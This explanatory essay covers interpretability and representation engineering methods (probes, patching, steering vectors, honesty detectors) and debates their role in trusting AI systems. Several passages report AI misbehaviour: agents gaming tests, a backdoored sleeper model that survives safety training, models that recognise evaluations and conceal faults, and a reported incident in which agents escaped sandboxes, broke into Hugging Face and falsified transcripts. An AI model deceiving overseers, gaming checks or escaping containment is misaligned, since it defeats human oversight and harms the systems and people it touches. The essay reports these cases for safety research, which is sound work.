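# Representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability as preparation for human-AI collaboration

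## What can be read and changed inside an AI model

Representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability are two families of methods for studying what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Representation engineering looks for patterns of internal activity that represent a concept, such as honesty, and uses them to monitor or change what the network does. Mechanistic interpretability breaks the network into parts and tries to explain how they work together to produce an answer. Researchers apply both mainly to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) expect that a better understanding of a model's inner workings will allow closer monitoring and control, and so make AI usable in settings where mistakes are dangerous.

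### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show non-experts how such a model works. The model should continue it with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, for example. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore has about 1.3 million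 numbers in its activations, not counting the intermediate results within each layer.

A layer has two working parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the activation at "of" can take up something from "Colosseum". It can draw only on earlier positions, never on later ones. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately; according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, it often supplies stored facts. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. If h₀ is the list for a token at the start, and a and m are the updates from attention and from the perceptron, then after 32 layers the model holds

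h₃₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₂ + m₃₂).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its form matters a good deal for everything that follows, because a sum has terms: one can ask how much a given part contributed, or add a term of one's own and let the rest of the computation proceed. (The equation is slightly idealised. Transformers also rescale the stream between steps, which Barez and colleagues leave out of their notation for simplicity.)

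After the last layer, a final step turns the activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the prediction at the last position extends the text. The program uses those probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, so each token in a chat reply takes a separate run.

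### Why access is not understanding

Anyone who has a copy of the model can record all of these numbers. The computer scientist David Bau calls this "an embarrassment of data" in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He says it can take a neuroscientist five years to look at a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes.

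The numbers inside a neural network are hard to interpret because nobody decided what they should mean. In ordinary software a programmer names the variables and writes the steps, but the developers of a neural network design only the training process, which strengthens or weakens internal connections until the answers improve. The resulting capabilities come without documentation and can take a form no one would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers through waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

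Reading the numbers one at a time does not get far either, since a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem to have nothing to do with each other. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. (A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents as a unit.) Researchers therefore tend to look for directions instead. A direction is a vector v, a list of numbers as long as the activation h, that they take to stand for a concept. To measure how strongly the concept is present they compute the product

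s = h · v,

that is, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A high s should mean that the concept is there.

Whether a direction inside a model represents a concept depends on the model having stored the concept as a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are stored this way, and the strong version is that all are. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) finds much better support for the weak version. Barez and colleagues reach a similar view and list counterexamples. A direction is therefore best treated as an approximation that still needs testing.

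### Reading a concept and showing that the model uses it

Bau reduces the study of a network's internals to two questions, what information the network contains and what information it uses. The questions sound similar, so researchers can easily answer one and believe they have answered both.

The standard tool for finding out what information a model contains is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a concept from the model's activations. To build a probe for truth, they run the model on statements labelled true or false, record the activations at some layer, and fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. They then test the probe on new statements. If it does well, they call the information decodable, meaning that a simple calculation can recover it from the activations.

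A flexible enough classifier can succeed by learning quirks of its training data. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. The real probe's accuracy minus the second probe's, called its selectivity, gives a better idea of what the activations hold than raw accuracy does. Even a sound probe doesn't answer Bau's other question, whether the model uses the information, because a model may carry information left over from an earlier step that no later layer uses.

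The same problem arises in a house with central heating. Suppose the boiler comes on whenever a thermometer in the hall reads below 18 degrees. The reading predicts the boiler perfectly, but the thermometer may be either the sensor that controls the boiler or a decoration hanging in the same cold air as the real sensor. Holding a hot cup of tea against the thermometer will show which it is, while watching it for another winter will not. If the boiler shuts off while the hall is still cold, the thermometer is the sensor.

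Researchers call the corresponding step in a model a causal intervention. They change an internal value and observe whether the output changes as predicted. In a simple case, Lincroft and colleagues first run the model on a sentence similar to the Colosseum one, but about the Eiffel Tower, and save the activations. They read the layer 20 activation at the token "Tower" by applying the model's final scoring step to it early, a technique called the logit lens. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. They then run the Colosseum sentence again and replace the layer 20 activation at the corresponding position with the saved one. The model's prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

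This is called activation patching. It shows that the transplanted activation was enough to produce the other city's answer in this sentence. A single swap shows little more than that, so researchers repeat it across many layers, positions and sentence pairs.

Replacing a value is only one way to intervene. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, the paper that gave that field its name, sort experiments by the claim they can support. Correlation is what a probe delivers. In manipulation, researchers strengthen or suppress the activity they have identified, to see whether it has any effect. Termination means removing it, to see whether the model needs it; recovery means stripping out the concept altogether and then putting only the identified activity back, to see whether that suffices. For a direction v of length one, removal is a short calculation:

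h′ = h − (h · v) v.

The new activation h′ has no component along v, so a linear probe that reads only along v can't recover the information. If the model then gets worse at the task, it was probably relying on that information, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If its performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because models often hold the same information in more than one place.

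Experiments have found a gap between what can be read from a model's activity and what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares the two in vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count very well from the activity for the objects, but patching that activity no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. These are image models with a narrow task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a preprint mostly from high-school students, offers weaker evidence of a related mismatch in language models, where the features that align best with a true/false probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

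Probes are still useful. Decodable information may be enough to raise an alarm, even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for suggesting what to test next, but reject them as proof that the model uses a concept or as a way to certify that the model is safe.

### Two starting points

Zou and colleagues describe representation engineering as top-down. Researchers start with a concept they already care about, give the model inputs that differ in that concept, and find the direction that separates the resulting activations. Zou and colleagues divide the work into reading, which locates the representation, and control, which modifies it to change the model's behaviour. They base this approach on the view in neuroscience that thinking can be explained by the joint activity of large populations of neurons, without first tracing the connections between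 them.

Mechanistic interpretability, as distinct from representation engineering, starts from a network's parts and builds up. Sharkey and colleagues divide the procedure into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler components, hypothesizing what each component does and how they interact, and testing the hypothesis. When this works, the result is a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The appeal over the top-down approach is that researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for, whereas a top-down search for honesty won't reveal a concept that nobody thought to name.

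In 2023 Zou and colleagues doubted the bottom-up programme because finding circuits took considerable manual effort and they thought circuits were unlikely to fully explain a network even in principle. Manual effort is now a weaker objection, since tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features, have automated part of the work. Whether circuits can in principle fully explain a network is still an open question, and Barez and colleagues concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

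The boundary between representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability is much less clear than their definitions suggest. Zou and colleagues insisted that representation engineering is no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry, though they added that "there can be overlap". Later surveys mostly treat representation engineering as part of mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues count looking for components that match a given concept as one of two methods within mechanistic interpretability, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes steering in its title. Barez and colleagues instead define work as mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports its claims by intervening on them. By that definition, a probe qualifies only once someone uses its direction to change the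 model.

Activation patching belongs to both approaches under any of these definitions. Researchers would replace the activation at layer 20 both to test whether a representation of the concept "Paris" controls the answer and to map how the model gets from the name of a monument to the name of a city. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of a study's evidence from its label. They can judge it better by what the researchers changed and whether the output changed as predicted.

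### What deeper collaboration would require

Deeper collaboration means giving an AI system longer tasks, wider access or a larger share in decisions, so that people check less of its work. For example, a coding assistant may propose a few lines at a time, and the programmer reads every line before accepting it, so a mistake takes a minute to fix. The same programmer may instead give an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) a task in the morning and come back in the evening. By then the agent has made hundreds of small choices, and the programmer sees a finished change and a set of passing tests. The tests may pass because the agent fixed the fault, or because it wrote code that recognises the tests and returns what they expect.

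The agent's written reasoning is worth reading in such a case, but studies have found that it does not fully match what happens inside the network. As Bau pointed out to Persuasion, the text is another of the network's outputs.

Before leaving the agent alone for the day, a sensible person would want to know what it represents and what it aims to do, including whether it represents the task as repairing the program or merely as passing the tests. They would also want to be able to correct it, ideally by changing only the faulty tendency, and to learn from it, since an agent that finds a better solution is more useful to a colleague who can understand why the solution works. Sharkey and colleagues set similar goals for their field: monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying internal mechanisms, and extracting knowledge that models have and people lack. Barez and colleagues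 call interpretability "a way to learn from a model, not just to audit and control it".

Some of these needs are harder to meet than others. Labelled examples of true and false statements are easy to collect, but no one has a reliable set of activations labelled with a model's real aims. Correction is hard for a different reason. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers who find and validate a mechanism may still be unable to reliably control the behaviour it produces. People can learn from a model only if they can follow the explanation.

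Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the two approaches can meet these needs. Arguments and theory can show why a method ought to work or where it must fail, but not how often it works or fails in practice. Laboratory experiments measure an effect on particular models and tasks, and case studies show in detail how a model reached particular answers. When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check a method's findings against it, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. For the most capable systems, evidence of what the methods contribute usually comes from the developers' own reports. Only studies with human participants can show whether people who have these tools understand or supervise a system better than people who do not.

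## The case for understanding AI systems before relying on them more, and the case against

A programmer who leaves a coding agent to work alone for a day relies mostly on evidence of how it behaved on earlier tasks and in its developer's tests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, thinks such evidence is not enough for the most powerful systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he argued that people need to see inside these systems before the economy and national security come to depend on them, and he called total ignorance of how they work "basically unacceptable". Some steps in his argument are better supported than others.

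### From passing tests to earning trust

Any set of test results is consistent with more than one account of what a model will do elsewhere. Suppose one coding agent repairs faults properly, and another does the same except when the file it is editing contains a certain phrase. Their test results will be identical unless a tester happens to include the phrase. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), studied a model with this kind of trigger and found that several standard forms of safety training, used together, did not remove the behaviour.

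People also rely on other technologies that haven't been tested in every case. Engineers don't test a bridge under every possible combination of lorries before it opens. They can extrapolate from a few load tests because they know how steel and concrete behave under the loads they didn't try. Developers of neural networks have no comparable theory for working out which untested cases resemble the tested ones.

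A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Amodei compares looking for deceit through a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists: the answers can be informative, but nobody should rely on them. A little probability shows why recognition matters. Let C stand for a model that conceals a fault during tests and F for a model that has no such fault. After a passed test,

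odds of C against F = earlier odds × P(pass | C) / P(pass | F).

If the concealing model recognises every test, it passes as often as the sound one. The fraction is then 1, so no number of passed tests helps us tell the two models apart.

Real cases are less extreme. Testers can copy conditions from actual use or check samples of finished work, and a model that recognises a test may behave no differently in it. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation without saying so. Evidence of misconduct has also accumulated. In 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings. By December 2026 his colleague Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team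 priorities update*, cited cyber exploits that Claude and other AIs had directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

Readings of internal activity might help distinguish sound models from ones that conceal a fault, because they aren't text that the model produces for a reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models of some type conceal a fault, and that a detector flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If the detector doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model conceals a fault falls from 10% to about 2%. This gain depends heavily on the 80% detection rate. If the detector catches only 30% of concealing models, perhaps because researchers trained it on cruder lies than the ones that matter, an unflagged model still has about an 8% chance of concealing a fault.

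Internal evidence is also only partly independent of behaviour. Researchers usually label a detector's training examples by what a model did or said, so a mistake about behaviour carries over into the detector. Dung and Mai add that representation engineering might fail if the behaviours that matter for safety have no stable internal representation. Even *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), which strongly favours looking inside models, cites work suggesting that several mechanistic explanations may be valid for the same behaviour. In that case, internal evidence would be ambiguous, as test results are.

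### Necessary, sufficient or useful

Even if all of this holds, whether people should examine the internals of AI systems before relying on them more depends on what they would lose by waiting, what else could protect them in the meantime, and which of three claims the advocate is making. The first is that examining internals is necessary for deeper collaboration, so that no other safeguard could justify longer tasks or wider access. One safe arrangement without internal checks would refute this. The second is that it is sufficient, so that a good internal check would justify longer tasks or wider access by itself. One model that passed the checks and then did serious harm would refute this. The third is that it is useful, lowering the risk by more than the same effort would elsewhere, which can only be established by comparing it with other methods.

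In a paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Sengupta and colleagues call internal transparency "not optional but a basic requirement" for aligned systems, because training on human feedback improves a model's outputs without checking the reasoning behind them. They want developers to build models for inspection from the start, with separable modules and permanent records that an auditor can trace. But they also write that tools such as activation patching don't yet scale to the most advanced models. If both statements are true, nobody can currently show that those models meet the basic requirement, a conclusion that goes much further than a call for better tools.

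Amodei comes close to calling understanding necessary for the most powerful systems, but he treats it as a matter of degree, with every advance improving the odds of a good outcome. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He opposed making such checks compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require. Instead, he wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release, and he favored export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability research.

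The mismatch in those dates is central to *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The memo argues that policymakers must either deploy powerful systems that nobody understands or slow down and fall behind. The mismatch is less certain than it looks, because it comes from comparing Amodei's forecast about interpretability with another forecast, that AI could match people's general abilities by 2027. The memo also recommends less than it would if understanding AI systems were a necessary condition for relying on them more. Federal agencies would fund the research and prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes uses, but they could still buy others. The case for understanding is also commercial, because opacity already keeps AI out of some work. Amodei's example is mortgage assessment, where the law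 requires explainable decisions.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat as an open question whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and this gap may widen as models grow. But they write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks.

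Other researchers see less reason to put understanding first. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, writes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Learning from failures is sensible when people notice and survive them. But if a model conceals a fault from tests, developers can't learn from it until it does damage, so looking inside the model would be most valuable for finding faults of this kind.

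AI companies seem unlikely to wait for full understanding in any case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model from November in order to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei, whose forecast for interpretability was in years, called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

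### People work together without reading brains

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, doubt that people need to look inside an AI system to trust it. In an article for Warwick Business School, they point out that people cooperate even though they can't inspect the roughly 100 billion neurons in each other's brains. People ask each other for reasons, pose hypothetical questions, and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI in the same way, both before its release and throughout its use.

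Those who argue against requiring this understanding first acknowledge that a language model's explanations may not match its computation, but reply that human explanations may have a similar problem. Psychologists have found that people often construct plausible reasons for a choice after the fact, without access to what caused it. On this view, human cooperation works because people test explanations instead of taking them at face value.

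However, trust between people depends on much more than conversation. A firm that hires a bookkeeper will talk to her, but it can also rely on references, an auditor, and courts that punish fraud. It can assume that she has roughly human goals and experiences, an assumption that Chater and Myers concede is much less secure for AI. Her weaknesses are also her own, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model share the same ones, so a question that draws a misleading answer from one copy may draw it from all of them.

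Cross-examination also tests only behaviour. Chater and Myers accept that a system that can keep its story consistent will pass whether or not it is sound, and they agree that internal analysis matters for safety. Their objection still shows that people do not always need to understand a system's internals before relying on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, or reads a short program line by line before using it, does not need to know about activations. The need grows as people check less and as the system gets better at staying consistent.

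### Finding a fault and repairing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI threatens human survival, argue that understanding an AI is not enough. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that reading an AI's thoughts "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking".

In 2024 researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. The researchers had already recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. According to those summaries, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come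 after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line computer program.

It is much less clear that this would work for a wrong aim. Developers can check arithmetic against known answers, but they need some other way to tell whether they have removed a suspected aim. If they train the model until a detector no longer finds the aim, they may have changed only what the detector picks up.

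Knowing what is wrong with an AI system can be useful even if no one can fix it. A programmer who learns that an agent represents its task as merely passing the tests can decide not to leave it unsupervised for the day, or can read every change it makes. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be, but they would still advocate spending a billion dollars on it.

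### Safeguards that fail together

Tests and internal checks are both imperfect, but people can use them together. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not expect interpretability alone to detect deception reliably. Dung and Mai report that he argued in 2025 for treating it as one of several layers of defence.

Defence in depth means combining several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers use it in nuclear power plants, for example. Dung and Mai calculate how much it can reduce risk. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a risk of 1%. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

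Partial overlap between the safeguards' failures raises the risk nearly as much as complete overlap. Suppose some shared condition defeats all ten safeguards in 5% of cases. The total risk is then at least 5%, however well the safeguards complement each other in the remaining cases. That is 500 million times the risk if the failures were independent.

Dung and Mai looked for such shared failure conditions across seven alignment techniques, including interpretability-based interventions. One condition is an extreme or sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Another is that developers will not adopt a safeguard that makes their product worse. They might reject a detector that slows every reply, for example. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many conditions affect several techniques, although the techniques also differ notably. Their analysis is theoretical and excludes safety evaluations,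 so it is still unknown how often tests and internal checks miss the same fault. The argument for looking inside models depends on how often that happens.

The same arithmetic can support interpretability. Dung and Mai recommend often prioritising a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. By that standard, a detector that misses many concealed faults could still be worth having if it catches some that the tests miss.

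### Full understanding or present problems

Researchers can show that a model has a certain fault by finding only the part of the model where it appears, but to show that the fault is absent they would need a nearly complete account of the model. Research that aims for such an account is called ambitious interpretability. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the standard with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on sparse autoencoders, has defended the ambitious approach.

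Researchers are a long way from that standard. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts. Sengupta and colleagues point out that the work takes a lot of computing and expert labour, and Chater and Myers doubt that it is practical to map functions that are spread across an entire network. The Federation's author also concedes that interpretability has sceptics, including Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025).

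In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged part of this pessimism. He claimed that most neurons in larger language models represent one central concept, and that much of the field, himself included, had misread the earlier evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of what it calls neuron poles have one main function. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, reportedly found it merely fine. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi considers it an important update if it checks out, but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Researchers who knew what most neurons respond to would still need to learn how those neurons work together.

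By then, Nanda's team at DeepMind had turned away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that the team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, tests on present-day models that stand in for the real problem. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Sparse autoencoders had also been disappointing, generally doing no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection (Astral Codex Ten, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*).

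A proxy task guards against what Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that don't hold up under scrutiny. But someone has to think of a problem before a proxy task can test for it. A team can get better at detecting lies that researchers planted and still learn little about the lies a more capable model might tell.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand networks fully. In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that he is concerned that the usual way of monitoring models, reading their outputs and written reasoning, will become less effective. Anthropic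 found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, which often requires knowing what a model was representing when it acted. His team now has to explain the conduct of systems already in use, although Amodei had wanted to understand AI systems before they became powerful.

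An incident in July 2026 shows that such an investigation can make little use of internal evidence. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. James Henry reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), a post on his personal blog, that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report. He adds that METR found the agents had successfully falsified small things in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI, however, maintained that its current monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the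 break-in. The monitor was not running at the time, so this claim is untested. If it is right, reading text would have been enough to stop the agents, and internal readings would have been useful mainly afterwards, to check transcripts that the agents had tampered with.

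## How representation engineering finds and changes a concept

To check an agent's transcript against its internal activity, we first have to find the part of that activity relevant to the question. Representation engineers do this by comparing the model's activity on prompts that differ, as far as possible, in only one concept.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

To find the concept of honesty in a model, for example, a researcher takes a few dozen ordinary statements and writes the same statement twice, once after an instruction to speak as an honest person and once after an instruction to speak as a dishonest one. Zou and colleagues use this design for what they call functions, which are processes a model carries out, such as lying. They record an activation at every token of the statement, because the model has to apply the instruction again for each token it produces.

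For a property of a text, such as how happy a scene is, researchers use a single template instead. It contains the scene, an instruction to consider the amount of happiness in it, and the unfinished sentence "The amount of happiness is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model answers.

For honesty, the researcher now has two groups of activations from the same layer. The simplest way to get a direction out of them is to average each group and subtract:

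v = mean(honest) − mean(dishonest).

Each activation also carries other features of its statement, such as topic and grammar. These vary between statements and mostly cancel, leaving what the instruction adds every time. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) then scales v to length one and orients it so that higher scores indicate that the concept is present.

Zou and colleagues mostly prefer principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. They subtract the activations within each pair and apply the analysis to the differences. The analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences have in common if they all ran from dishonest to honest. So the researchers flip the sign of every second difference, which puts half of them on each side of zero and makes the shared part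 the largest source of spread. The resulting direction, called the first principal component, could point toward either honesty or dishonesty, and they need a few labelled examples to tell which. They report that between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find the direction.

The next step is to score prompts that weren't used to find the direction. Prompts from the same batch make this test too easy. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify what a character in a dialogue feels, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues of the same five kinds as the training dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded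 most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of their dialogues.

### The arithmetic with three numbers

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the honest activations average (0.9, 1.0, 0.5) and the dishonest ones (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Then

v = (0.6, 0.8, 0),

which already has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The third entry is 0 because the groups do not differ there on average. With the score s = h · v, the honest mean gets 1.34 and the dishonest mean 0.34. Their midpoint, 0.84, is a reasonable threshold if both groups are about equally spread out.

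Now the model produces a new activation, h = (0.5, 0.3, 0.7). Its score is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.54,

which is below 0.84 and so reads as dishonest. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv.

With α = 0.5, the new activation is (0.8, 0.7, 0.7). Its score is 1.04, which counts as honest. All later layers compute from this activation.

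None of this proves that the model was dishonest or that it is now honest. The rise from 0.54 to 1.04 is no evidence at all, because for any v of length 1

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α.

Adding 0.5v raises the score by exactly 0.5 in any network, even an untrained one, so researchers can only tell whether the change had an effect by reading what the model writes afterward.

The first reading, 0.54, is informative, but less so than the word "dishonest" suggests. It means that the activation resembles, along one direction, those the model had when told to play a liar. The model might be deceiving its user, or it might be writing lines for a con artist in a play. The detector also ignores the third entry, which is 0.7 in the new activation but averaged 0.5 in both training groups. If the model represents another kind of deception in that entry, this detector can't detect it.

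### Where to add the vector, and how much

Each layer yields its own vector, and these vectors represent somewhat different things. Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts in which a user says they feel an emotion with prompts in which the user says they don't. At the emotion word, early layers gave similar readings for both, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version had dropped almost to zero. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for more. Early layers showed no systematic difference in the reading for "terrified" between the two doses. In late layers the reading was clearly higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the token just before Claude's reply. The researchers therefore used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their analyses.

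Zou and colleagues choose the layer that does best on a small labelled set. A layer that works for reading may be a poor place to steer, since later layers may not use what a probe can find there. Many researchers steer several layers at once. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 11 adds to it, and the total push can be much larger than the same α would produce at one layer.

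The strength α means little unless compared with the size of the activation. In the three-number example, h has length 0.91, so adding 0.5v moves it by more than half its length. Sofroniew and colleagues state strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and they used 0.5 in one of their main experiments. Researchers generally choose α by experiment. If it is too small, the output stays the same, and if it is too large, the text deteriorates or, as *SteeringControl* (2025) found for some combinations of model and method, other behaviours change too. The output may not change gradually as α increases. According to the LessWrong post *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction?*, Sofroniew and colleagues found that a hard enough push along the anger vector produced something qualitatively different from anger.

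### The first honesty experiments

Steering a model by adding a difference between activations slightly predates the term "representation engineering." In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed activation addition, which takes the difference between activations on individual prompts and adds it while the model runs. Because it averages over so few prompts, the resulting vector also contains any other differences between them. Nina Rimsky and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference over many pairs of prompts. Rimsky's early experiments, which Zou and colleagues cite, aimed among other things to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

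Zou and colleagues' main example was honesty, which they distinguish from truthfulness. A truthful model avoids saying false things, while an honest one says what it believes, even if it is mistaken. They began with truthfulness, testing Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions. The standard procedure scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its wording. The researchers instead scored each answer along a truthfulness direction and chose the highest-scoring one. They found this direction separately from 50 science questions, from six sample questions paired with false answers, and from five examples that one of the models had written.

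Averaged across three model sizes, accuracy was 32.3% with the standard procedure and 56.8% to 60.7% with the three directions. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%. The researchers also asked the models to rate the truth of each answer in words, which gave 47.2% on average. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this beat one of the three directions, at 50.3% against 49.6%. The method still used some labels, because the researchers chose the layer and the sign with small labelled sets.

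The agreement between such different sources is good evidence that these models carried decodable information about truth that their word probabilities didn't reflect. Zou and colleagues attributed the gap largely to dishonesty, with the models knowingly giving answers that deviated from what they represented as true, but that doesn't follow. Common misconceptions appear often in text, so a network trained to predict text assigns them a high probability, and the standard procedure measures that probability without prompting the model to judge whether the answer is true. When the researchers did ask the largest model for that judgment, it scored 59.2%, which closed roughly three quarters of the gap.

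To study honesty itself, the researchers built a detector and ran it on each token of a chatbot's replies. In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D-minus and has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook. Asked what it would tell the teacher, it first admits the D-minus. When the user adds that it must not get a bad grade, it claims a B-plus and says that this is a lie. These are demonstrations on chosen examples, and a reader of this transcript would not have needed the detector because the model says it is lying.

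The researchers also steered models towards honesty and reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA over the unmodified model, which they described as the best result at the time. By their own definitions, though, TruthfulQA measures truthfulness rather than honesty. Steering could have raised the score by making the model say what it represented as true, or by making it generally more likely to reject familiar claims.

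### Training the change into the weights

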